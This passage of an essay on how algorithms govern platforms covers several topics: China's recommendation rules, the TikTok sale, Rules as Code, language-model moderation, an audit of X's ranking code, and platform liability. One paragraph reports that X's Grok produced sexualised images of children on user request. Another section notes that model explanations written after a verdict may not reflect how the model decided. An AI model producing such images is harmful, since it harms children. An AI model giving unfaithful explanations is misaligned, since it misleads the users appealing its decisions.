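The provisions also require companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register within ten working days of launch. Each must file the type of algorithm it uses, a self-assessment of its risks and a description for publication. The regulator published the first 30 descriptions in August 2022. ByteDance's entry for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, explained that the software gauges people's interests from what they click on, comment on and like, which users could already have guessed. The regulator receives more information than it publishes, so the state learns much more about ranking from the filings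 than the public does.

Users do gain some rights that most Americans lack. Operators must tell them that an algorithm is choosing what they see, let them easily switch off personalised recommendations, and let them delete the tags the software uses to describe them. But switching off personalisation doesn't remove the official material, which operators must show to everyone.

A fine under the provisions can't exceed 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, which is too little to matter to ByteDance. The regulator instead relies on campaigns and summonses. From November 2024 to February 2025, it and three other agencies ran a campaign that required companies to check their own software for feeds that trap people in one kind of content, manipulated trending lists, delivery times so short that couriers had to race, and higher prices for regular customers. In September 2025 the regulator reprimanded Xiaohongshu,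 an app for sharing lifestyle tips, because celebrity gossip kept filling its trending list, and demanded action against the staff responsible. The regulator can therefore reprimand a company for a trending list that accurately reflects what people are reading.

Friedmann judges that the provisions partly address hidden demotion but fall short on fairness, transparency and redress. A Chinese user whose posts lose readers can turn off the recommendations she sees, but that doesn't tell her whether the operator has demoted her posts.

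### TikTok: a law about who trains the model

The US Congress also worried about a recommendation algorithm, TikTok's, which a Chinese company controlled. According to the journalist Charlie Savage, supporters of the 2024 law on TikTok feared that China's government could collect data on Americans or use the algorithm to manipulate public opinion. The First Amendment would have made it very hard for Congress to tell TikTok what to promote. Congress instead required a change of owner and left the ranking alone.

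The law accepted only a "qualified divestiture". The president had to find that no foreign adversary controlled the app any longer and that the sale ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. A program could check one condition in the law, which counts a company as foreign-controlled if people or firms from an adversary country own at least 20 percent of it.

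ByteDance also needed Beijing's consent to hand the algorithm over, because China had put recommendation technology on its list of controlled exports in 2020.

The deadline passed in January 2025 without a sale. Congress had allowed the president a single extension of 90 days, but Donald Trump ordered repeated delays for a year, beginning with the 75 days described in The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West*. To reassure the app stores and hosting companies that still risked fines, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote letters promising not to enforce the law against them. At least ten companies received one, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objected that the Justice Department was in effect letting the president cancel Congress's foreign-affairs legislation whenever he found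 it inconvenient. The statute had the support of Congress and the Supreme Court, but unlike a filter that blocks uploads automatically, it depended on officials to apply it, and it had almost no effect for a year because the executive declined to do so.

The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the software company, and Silver Lake, an investment firm, led the group that bought control, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). American and other investors own 80.1 percent of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, according to Creator Handbook's *U.S. lifts TikTok ban on federal government devices*. ByteDance's stake is 0.1 percentage points below the legal limit. Reuters had reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance would keep the American business operations and give up control of data, content and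 the algorithm.

On paper, the joint venture supervises what about 200 million Americans see. Its board is mostly American, and it keeps the algorithm on Oracle's cloud servers. Tubefilter's *TikTok's return to U.S. government devices represents easing tensions* (2026) quotes the Justice Department's finding that the venture "has revised the content recommendation algorithm" that ByteDance developed. "Revised" could mean anything from training a new model on American users' behaviour to adjusting a few weights. The finding therefore does not show how much of ByteDance's model remains, or whether ByteDance's engineers still supply improvements.

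The finding also rests on thin evidence. A separate act of 2022 banned the app from government devices, so the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) had to advise whether federal employees could use it again. It concluded that the American version no longer posed the risks behind that ban, relying on statements in a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) then withdrew the White House guidance on the ban in August. The full headline of Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the reasoning as a claim that "owned" no longer meant "owned".

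Investors in rival companies sued in March 2026, and a whistleblower using the name John Doe approached their lawyers about two weeks later. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), the investors allege that ByteDance and the American company still have a deep operational relationship, and that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and push propaganda at them. If they are right, the deal meets the law's numerical condition but fails its main one. The investors have money at stake, and the reassurances come from the joint venture and an administration that arranged the sale, so neither side is neutral. An outsider would need the training data and the records of who changed the model to find out which side is right.

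Congress wrote a rule that a lawyer can check by reading a share register, and a standard that someone would have to check by examining the software. The rule is much easier to check, and the buyers could design the deal to meet it.

### Rules as Code

None of these laws replaced its text with a program. A movement called Rules as Code comes closest to trying. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, found no settled definition of the term. One definition he cites, by the Australian researcher Tim de Sousa, is the drafting of rules in languages that computers can read and use. The idea has spread mainly through tax offices, benefits agencies and legislative drafting offices.

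In a 2018 trial, New Zealand officials rewrote parts of two acts, on local tax rebates and on holiday pay, as text and code side by side. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales published its regulation on charity raffles and similar games with a version in code. The Dutch tax administration writes rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that both tax lawyers and computers can read. French researchers developed Catala, a programming language for statutes. Legislatures usually state a general rule in one article and the exceptions in others, which ordinary programming languages handle awkwardly. Catala lets programmers write the rule and its exceptions in the same order as the statute, with each piece of code beside the article it translates. While encoding French family benefits, the researchers found an error in the government's calculator.

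Denmark changed how ministries draft laws rather than publishing code. Since 2018, they have had to check whether each new bill is ready for digital administration. One of the seven principles they follow is that a law should allow officials to process cases automatically, which favours objective criteria over discretion. The preference for simple questions that Citron had feared thus became official policy. Of all the evidence since 2017, the Danish requirement supports De Filippi and Hassan most directly, because it applies to every bill, including those unrelated to technology.

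Advocates make three main claims. The first is that writing a draft law in both text and code lets officials test it before parliament votes. Suppose a ministry drafts a housing benefit for families that earn less than 2,000 euros a month. Officials could run the code on 100,000 sample households and see that a family earning 1,999 euros would lose its whole benefit after a two-euro raise. De Sousa and a colleague want drafters to write the text and code at the same time, so that a problem in one leads to a change in the other.

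Advocates also claim that if a government published one official translation of a statute into software, mistakes would be easier to find and would need to be corrected only once. At present every bank, payroll company and agency writes its own version, and each can get it wrong, as Colorado's programmers did. Some advocates expect more than better software. A working paper for the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, predicted "a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself", as quoted by Diver.

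Other supporters have more modest aims. Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation on the island of Jersey, wants people to mark up the logic of a statute so that computers can help readers follow it. He argues that the work is not really about automating legal decisions, and he wants every piece of markup to be traceable to the text, with no assumptions added.

Diver worked on COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by Mireille Hildebrandt. Hildebrandt had earlier argued that software leaves its users nothing to interpret. Diver orders the uses of code from those that leave the law as it is to those that would replace it.

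| Use of code | Example | What prevails if text and code differ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that help people search statutes | Online collections of laws | The text |
| A tool for testing drafts | New Zealand's trial | The text |
| A translation for others to use | The New South Wales raffle rules | The text |
| A program with which officials decide cases | Colorado's benefits system | The text, if somebody notices |
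| Law that a legislature enacts as code and machines enforce | An idea that few advocates support | The code |

His main objection is that advocates misunderstand what a legal rule is. Many treat a statute as an instruction that would carry itself out if lawmakers worded it precisely enough. In his view, the openness of ordinary language is part of how law works. Nobody can foresee every case, so people settle what a rule means when they apply it, and they can argue about it. A rule in code produces its result before anyone has argued about its meaning. He also distinguishes legality, in which citizens share in making rules and disputing their meaning, from legalism, in which they only comply. He thinks people who call citizens "consumers of rules" are already close to legalism.

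That objection is strongest for standards such as fairness and hardship. It is much weaker for a tax rate or an age limit, since nobody needs to deliberate about whether an applicant is 65. Governments that use Rules as Code have mostly chosen rules of this kind. Diver accepts that some of the approaches could strengthen legal protection, and that statutes are often obscure and expensive to consult. He would presumably object less to the German limits on clips than to a fully automatic filter, because a person makes the final decision and the user can argue with that person.

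His other worry applies even to simple rules. A benefits calculator has no legal authority, but people treat its answer as the law. Whoever designs it also decides which questions to ask, and a family that never sees the question about illness won't learn that illness could affect its benefits. The New South Wales raffle rules raise the same problem. If a mistake in the official code wrongly clears a charity's raffle, the raffle is still illegal under the text, and the charity would have to explain to a court that it had relied on the government's own translation of the law.

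## 2023 to 2026: language models in moderation and ranking

Advocates of Rules as Code want officials to translate statutes into programs. Platform operators can skip that translation for their own rules. They give the written policy and a user's post to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which classifies the post as breaking the policy or not. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this "policy-as-prompt" moderation.

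### Putting the policy into the prompt

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that joins an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt. The model returns a label (violation or no violation), a probability that the post breaks the policy, and its reasoning. The operator can still set a threshold on the probability, as with a classifier. The paper's example prompt also contains the post author's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts.

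Plaza's classifier removed the post of the woman who quoted an insult to complain about it. To prevent such errors, reviewers would have to relabel many similar posts and engineers would have to retrain the classifier. With a language model, someone at Plaza can instead add a sentence to the policy saying that users may quote abuse to report it, and the change takes effect with the next post.

| | Trained classifier | Language model with the policy in its prompt |
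|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Collect new examples and retrain | Edit the text |
| Consistency | Same score for the same post until engineers retrain it | Verdict can shift with the wording of the prompt |
| Explanation | A number | Written reasons, which may not be what decided the case |
| Cost of each verdict | Low | Higher, and slower |

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and use with their own policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents the ability to change rules quickly as the model's main advantage. The company had already used a similar model internally. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI often launches new products under strict policies and adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the products.

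OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The report's results are F1 scores, which fall when a system misses violations or flags innocent posts. On OpenAI's own moderation test from 2022, both sizes of the new model scored 82.9 percent and the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking scored 79.8. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 Thinking scored slightly higher, with 81.0 percent against 79.3 and 79.9 for the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard.

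The cost matters less if the operator uses both tools. Plaza could run its cheap classifier on all of its million daily posts and send the language model only the 10,455 that fall between the two thresholds, which would otherwise need 21 reviewers. This weakens the reason Kaplow's analysis gave operators to prefer rules, because an operator with a language model can afford to apply a standard as open as "no abuse".

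Software can also draft the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that looks up material on a subject and writes moderation rules for it. In several subject areas, a fixed moderation model labelled posts almost as accurately with these drafts in its prompt as with sections written by experts. This test rewards rules that one particular model applies well, whether or not a user could follow them. Danish ministries draft laws with automatic processing in mind, but they have a reason to keep the text readable because the people bound by it can read it. An operator that adopted machine-drafted prompts would not have that reason.

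### Do the verdicts follow the text?

Neumann and Turk think the current obstacles to wide use, such as cost, bias and weaker results outside English, will shrink as models improve. They object instead that a written policy can't fully control what a model does with it. Researchers have tested this by changing the policy's wording while keeping the posts the same.

Small models can be unstable. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reworded the instruction or swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", without changing the rule.

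| Model and test | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97 percent false alarms | 33 percent | 49 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21 percent false alarms | 16 percent | 24 percent |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26 percent false alarms, 6 percent misses | 4 percent false alarms, 46 percent misses | 30 percent false alarms, 6 percent misses |

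Swapping two letters changed Gemma from removing too much to missing nearly half of the violations. All three models are small, date from 2024 and are far behind the best of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence of what a large operator would get today. A smaller operator might still choose a model of this size to save money.

The hardest cases involve words that can be an insult from one speaker and a friendly greeting from another. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several systems on slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed. It compared the systems' verdicts with the test's labels using kappa, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every system scored below zero, worse than chance, on the n-word. The systems did best on a slur whose reclaimed use has spread to dominant groups and worst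 on words reclaimed within Black communities.

Google's ShieldGemma, the best of the systems built for moderation, improved with guidance, but only because it then gave every post, including insults, a lower probability of being a violation. Plaza could have had the same effect by raising a threshold. The test included older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may handle slurs better. But the systems differed so much that an operator's choice of system would also affect which posts were removed, even under an identical policy.

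An operator can also shift a model's verdicts without changing the rules, by giving it a political persona. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had the same models judge posts while playing people with different political views. When Llama-3.1-70B judged one collection of abusive posts, personas who shared an ideology agreed with a kappa of 0.56, and personas with different ideologies agreed with a kappa of 0.39. On 96 percent of the posts, at least one persona disagreed with the others. The split was smaller on a collection of hate speech, but it grew with the size of the model. A larger model will not necessarily solve the problem, since it may follow its assigned persona more closely.

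The written reasons also call for caution. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers obtained a verdict and then, in a second message, asked the model to explain it and quote the relevant lines of the policy. A user would see a fluent explanation with real quotations, but the model produced it after it had decided. If the explanation doesn't match how the model reached its verdict, the user may spend her appeal arguing against a reason that played no part in the decision.

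*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes removing the policy from the prompt. The software stores past decisions and judges a new post by the most similar ones, so changing a rule means relabelling old cases. Klonick reports that Facebook's reviewers also reasoned from earlier examples. The wording of a policy would no longer affect decisions, but users would have no rule to read, only past decisions if the operator published them.

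### An audit of X's ranking code

Platforms have also begun to use language models in ranking, and X offers the best view of how. Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023, when Elon Musk said that outsiders could use it to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X updated this collection in July 2023 and again in September 2025, when it added Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten system. Bekavac and Mayer audited the older collection, as updated in September 2025, because X's help pages still pointed to it.

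The collection has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, and X left out the weights, thresholds and prompts. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from the finished feed. They listed the components that X had publicly described as new or active, found the code that assembles the feed, and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They set aside code that the feed never calls and recorded a missing part wherever a decision depended on something outside the published code. They used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and trace references, checked every claim themselves, and then graded each component.

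| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The limit of 48 hours on a post's age |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The factor for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | That the software calls a hidden service, and what comes back | Grok's labels |
| IV, opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds |

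### One reply, from writing to feed

Bekavac and Mayer trace how X's software determines whether to show a woman's reply to a man who does not follow her. The woman pays for X's blue checkmark.

About 35 sources can supply posts from outside his network, and one of them picks up her reply. The code shows the sources but not which ones X has switched on. The software drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or he has already seen it. Those rules are grade I, and anyone can check them. Next, the software uses other services to find out whether she has the checkmark, how close the reply is to his interests and, if X has switched this on, how Grok has labelled it.

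A model called Navi, which X has not released, then predicts how likely he is to react in each of 15 ways. The software multiplies the predictions by weights and adds them up, as in the formula Facebook used. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because he doesn't follow her, and by 0.75 again because her post is a reply, so 40 points become 22.5. Four filters can still remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If none of them does, the software places it among advertisements, suggested accounts and about twenty other kinds of item.

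The two factors are defaults that X can override outside the published code. X published 30 of the weights, all set to 0.0. With those values every post would score zero and the feed would have no order, so X must be using other values. Because the code lets 22 of the weights take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, an outsider can't tell whether some reactions help or hurt a post.

### Thirteen missing parts

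The audit found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not publish.

| Missing part | What an outsider can't find out | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Navi ranking model | How it scores posts | III |
| The Phoenix ranking model | Whether and how this alternative ranks posts | III |
| Services that compare users' and posts' interests | How similarity affects ranking | III |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | How an author's reputation affects ranking | II |
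| Grok's prompts and model | How it produces labels | III |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | What each label covers, including the political ones | IV |
| Identifiers of Grok's topic categories | Which topic a score refers to | III |
| Source of the "evergreen" list | What earns a post a place on it | IV |
| Contents of the evergreen video index | Which old videos the software can bring back | III |
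| Source of the gold, gray and legacy checkmarks | Who gets one | IV |
| The product behind the video carousel | How X chooses videos for it | IV |
| The 30 weights in use | Which reactions X rewards | II |
| On/off switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Which components run at all | II |

X has good reasons for some of the gaps. Competitors could copy a published model, and spammers could adjust their posts to a published threshold. Bekavac and Mayer accept this, but outsiders can't check whether secrecy protects the service in any particular case.

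Paid reach shows how a rule can become harder to see without clearly ending. The code of March 2023 multiplied the scores of paying authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the example, the doubling would have more than offset both reductions, since 2 × 0.5625 is 1.125. These boosts are gone from the 2025 code. The checkmark is now one of the Navi model's inputs about a post, and nobody outside X can measure its effect. A model trained on feeds that gave paying users priority could continue to favour them, but one can't tell from the code whether this one does. A separate service, which still supplies push notifications, puts paying authors first by default.

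Outside measurements support part of this account. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, found that on Twitter before it became X, holders of the old free checkmark, such as businesses and officials, got less exposure in the ranked feed than paying users. Those accounts also got less exposure than users with no checkmark, which a boost for paying users doesn't explain.

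### Labels without definitions

When X has the feature on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including "spam", "low quality" and a score for "slop", meaning worthless mass-produced content. The published code receives these annotations but doesn't define them. In the 2023 system, trained classifiers made such decisions, and a researcher with access could at least have studied them. Bekavac and Mayer warn against trusting a label's name. Files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, included a "safety blocklist" containing the addresses of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

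Publishing Grok's prompts would help, but it would not make the labels reproducible. The software labels each post once and stores the result, so every viewer's feed uses the same label. An auditor who ran the same model on the same post might get a different label, so X would also have to release the stored ones.

One annotation labels a post's political inclination, for example as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it "only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, factor or model input that contradicts this. However, the software can count how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each user and log the totals with that user's identity. The logging is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or how Grok distinguishes left from right. That distinction is not purely technical, since in June 2025 Musk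 invited users to send in "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true, for Grok's training.

The audit describes published code, which may not be the code that runs. In 2023 Musk said that X would change its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the older collection has had only two substantial updates. Bekavac and Mayer also counted 36 references to settings that no longer exist, in code that the feed no longer calls. Some of these references belong to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, similar to Plaza's ban on Lantern. An auditor who had not checked whether anything still called those filters could have wrongly accused X of running them in 2025.

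### The code X published in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new algorithm within a week and to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code appeared on 20 January. Its core is Phoenix, a model that was switched off in the older code and has been rebuilt on the design of xAI's Grok-1. In the accompanying description, X (2026) claimed to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict their reactions to each new post.

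X withheld the weights "for security reasons", though Twitter had published figures for them in 2023. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that such releases give a "pretense" of transparency. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model. He also said that the old system counted real likes and replies, while the new one relies on predictions. That overstates the change, because the 2023 formula already used predictions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains. The new system differs in how much it leaves to the model.

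The next update listed in X's description, on 15 May, added a miniature Phoenix with two layers, on which outsiders can run the whole process, and Grox, a set of tools that sort posts by category, detect spam and enforce X's policies. In July Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check that it matches the code X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would close the largest gap in Bekavac and Mayer's audit.

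On 13 August X published much more, including real weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them. A like counts 0.5, a reply 5 and copying a post's link 20, while a report counts −234. Following a link out of X counts 0.2, so links now earn a little credit in the formula, unlike in the January version that PPC Land analysed. The factor of 0.75 for accounts the viewer doesn't follow is still there. Here is how four of the weights would act on one post, with invented predictions for one viewer:

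| Predicted reaction | Chance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4 percent | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.5 percent | 5 | 0.025 |
| Copied link | 0.1 percent | 20 | 0.020 |
| Report | 0.002 percent | −234 | −0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.060 |

Many users divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies one viewer's predicted chance of reacting. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. But if the model raised this viewer's chance of reporting the post tenfold, to 0.02 percent, the post's total score would fall by about 70 percent. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day. They also said that, to guard against organised campaigns, a report affects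 ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed.

The August code also contains a boost for authors with few followers and an emergency label that keeps a post out of home feeds and puts a warning in front of it. The release is so large that its most widely shared summary came from Grok, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post whose writer went through the code instead. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory, lists the remaining gaps, including Phoenix's trained values, Grox's prompts and several severity cut-offs that X replaced with 9.99. Its anonymity makes it weak evidence, but anyone can check it against the public files.

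### Learned rules, written numbers

In 2017 Hassan and De Filippi forecast that machine learning would make rules in code more flexible and harder to understand, and that the rules might differ from person to person. X's feed fits much of this forecast. In the example, Phoenix infers from the man's history what makes a post attractive to him, and nobody at X wrote that down. Thickstun thinks even X's own engineers are losing their understanding of how such decisions are made.

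The 2025 code also gives some support to the forecast about unequal rules. Its values can differ between experimental groups, and the software passes a viewer's paid status to the system that sets those values. Two people could therefore get different formulas as well as different predictions, though the published code doesn't show whether X uses different formulas in practice.

But people still write an important part of the rule. Someone at X decided that a copied link is worth 40 times a like, that strangers' posts lose a quarter of their score and that small accounts deserve help. These numbers meet Ződi and Bódig's requirement that a norm have an author. When users misread the number for reports, the developers could explain what they meant by it. Nobody intended Phoenix's learned values, so nobody could explain them in the same way.

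For moderation, Hassan and De Filippi were right that software would become flexible, but they expected the flexibility to come from examples. With language models it comes largely from the text of the rule. Florida could now put its hardship clause into a prompt with a family's application, and no engineer would have to set the threshold for hardship at half of income. The model would instead apply a meaning of "hardship" that it had learned elsewhere. The state would therefore choose an interpretation of its own law when it chose a model, probably without noticing, just as Colorado's programmers did not notice that they were interpreting the Medicaid rules.

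Anyone who checked Colorado's software could at least compare it with the statute. Platform users also have a written policy, but the operator may give its model a different text. If X's software labels a reply as spam and fewer people see it, its author can read X's public rules but not the model's prompt.

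## 2023 to 2026: who answers for a platform's rules

When X's software labels a reply as spam, the person who wrote it may want somebody at the company to explain or remove the label. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described why people in this position often can't find anyone to do so. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software was partly at fault, but programmers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed, and each could blame the others. She identified four barriers to accountability in computing, and each could protect Plaza from being held accountable.

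| Barrier | What it means | How Plaza could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people build a system that nobody seems responsible for the harm | A manager chose the category, reviewers labelled the examples and an engineer set the threshold |
| Bugs | People treat software errors as unavoidable, like bad weather | Plaza apologises for a "technical error" and changes nothing |
| Blaming the computer | People speak as if the machine had decided | A spokesperson says that the algorithm removed the post |
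| Ownership without liability | Companies claim full rights in their software but refuse responsibility for its effects | The terms of service forbid copying the code and promise nothing about its results |

People often confuse responsibility with liability, which mainly concerns who has to pay for a harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Nissenbaum cared more about answerability, meaning that somebody has to explain and justify what they did, even if nobody can make them pay. To require this of platform operators, a law has to settle who answers, for which choice, to whom, on what evidence and with what remedy. Since 2023 the European Union and the United States have settled these questions very differently.

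### Who answers

The DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024. It puts its duties on the company that runs the service, whichever employee, contractor or model made a choice. If Plaza demotes the reporter's scam warning, Plaza has to explain why, whether an engineer set the factor or a classifier misread the post. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the duties grow with size. The strictest apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must also employ compliance officers who report directly to top management, which makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about a problem. Small companies are exempt from most of the duties, so the chess club does not have to set up a complaints department.

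American law mostly holds the person who wrote the post responsible. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy removed some of them, so an operator that moderated nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars treating an operator as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Plaza, the neighbour can sue the user but not Plaza. Section 230 also protects operators that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable.

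Section 230 comes close to writing ownership without liability into law, since Plaza controls what users see but seldom has to defend that control in court. Its supporters reasonably argue that without this shield, any of Plaza's million daily posts could lead to a lawsuit, so Plaza would remove whatever looked risky. The DSA gives operators a weaker shield. They aren't liable for an illegal post until they know about it, and then they have to act quickly.

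Neither law was written for software that makes the posts itself. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok undressed children and put them in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. A user typed each request, Grok made the picture and X displayed it, so this is a problem of many hands that includes a machine. Section 230 covers information that *another* person provides, so an operator whose own model drew the picture has a weaker claim to its protection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. It opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, and under the DSA it can ask whether X assessed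 the risk before it offered the feature.

### For which choice

American victims have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over what a platform's operator did with a post instead of over the post itself. Courts disagree about which of an operator's choices count as its own acts.

| Case | What the operator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) | Offered a filter that showed users' speed, which two boys and their driver used shortly before a fatal crash | The court let the claim go ahead |
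| *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) | Recommended Islamic State videos on YouTube | The Supreme Court did not decide whether Section 230 applies |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died trying it | The court let part of the claim go ahead |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) | Allegedly fed racist material to a man who then murdered nine people in a church | The court dismissed the case under Section 230 |

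*Gonzalez* was the Supreme Court's first chance to say whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos to people likely to be interested. The day it decided *Gonzalez*, the court also ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that operators do not aid terrorists merely by letting them use a service whose software matches all kinds of content to viewers in the same way. The Gonzalez family's claim had little chance under that ruling, so the justices sent it back without interpreting Section 230.

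Two appeals courts have since reached opposite answers. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had treated curated feeds as the operators' own expression. The judges reasoned that if TikTok's feed is its own speech for the purposes of state regulation, it is also its own speech when a mother sues over it, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. In *M.P.*, the Fourth Circuit compared ranking to a newspaper's decision about where to print an article, and so treated it as part of publishing, which Section 230 protects.

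The argument in *Anderson* is appealing because it stops operators from claiming a feed as their own speech in one case and disowning it in another. But selecting posts can be both the operator's own expression and the publication of other people's words, as when a newspaper chooses which readers' letters to print. Section 230 bars anyone from treating an operator as the publisher of those words, and selecting and arranging them is what publishers do. *Anderson* could also remove most of Section 230's protection, since every feed puts posts in some order. A court could take a middle way by distinguishing a list that merely has an order from software that pushes a particular video to a particular child who did not look for it, though judges would have to draw that line case by case.

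Other plaintiffs avoid the question by leaving the posts out of their claims. They object to features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds, as the plaintiffs in the Snap case had objected to the speed filter. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded a young woman $6 million. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's case over children's safety. Neither jury had to decide whether a particular post should have been online. The companies object that design and content can't be separated, because an endless feed of dull posts would hold nobody's attention. They have a point, but the design of many products depends on their content, and companies still choose that design. A casino, for example, chooses its carpets and lighting, even though they wouldn't keep anyone there without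 the games.

The DSA explicitly makes operators answer for single decisions, such as a removal or demotion, and makes the largest operators answer for their systems as well. Every year, these largest operators must assess four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and well-being. They must examine how their ranking, moderation, terms, advertising and use of data contribute to each group, and then act against the risks they find.

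The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November 2026 tests how far that duty extends. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They said the harm came from repetition. The more a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them appear in For You, TikTok's main feed.

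This can happen without anybody at the company wanting it. In an invented example, a feed shows 100 videos a day, five on each of twenty themes. One viewer is unhappy and finishes sad videos twice as often as videos on any other theme. The next day, the software gives each theme the share of the feed that it had among the videos she finished.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
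| Sad videos out of 100 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 46 | 63 |

She never asked for sad videos, and a moderator who checked any one of them would find nothing to remove. If a "not interested" button halved the theme's weight once, a single day of ordinary watching would undo it. TikTok's actual software is far more complicated, but the Commission reports much the same weakness. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok therefore has to answer for choosing to learn from what people watch and for how much repetition it allows.

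### To whom

European users can challenge a platform's decisions themselves. When Plaza demotes the reporter's warning, it has to send her a statement of reasons explaining what it did, which facts and which law or term of service it relied on, and whether software found the post or made the decision. She then has at least six months to complain to Plaza free of charge, and Plaza may not let software alone decide the complaint. If Plaza rejects it, she can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. Plaza pays the body's fees, while she pays nothing or a small sum. A ruling in her favour does not bind Plaza, but she can still go to court.

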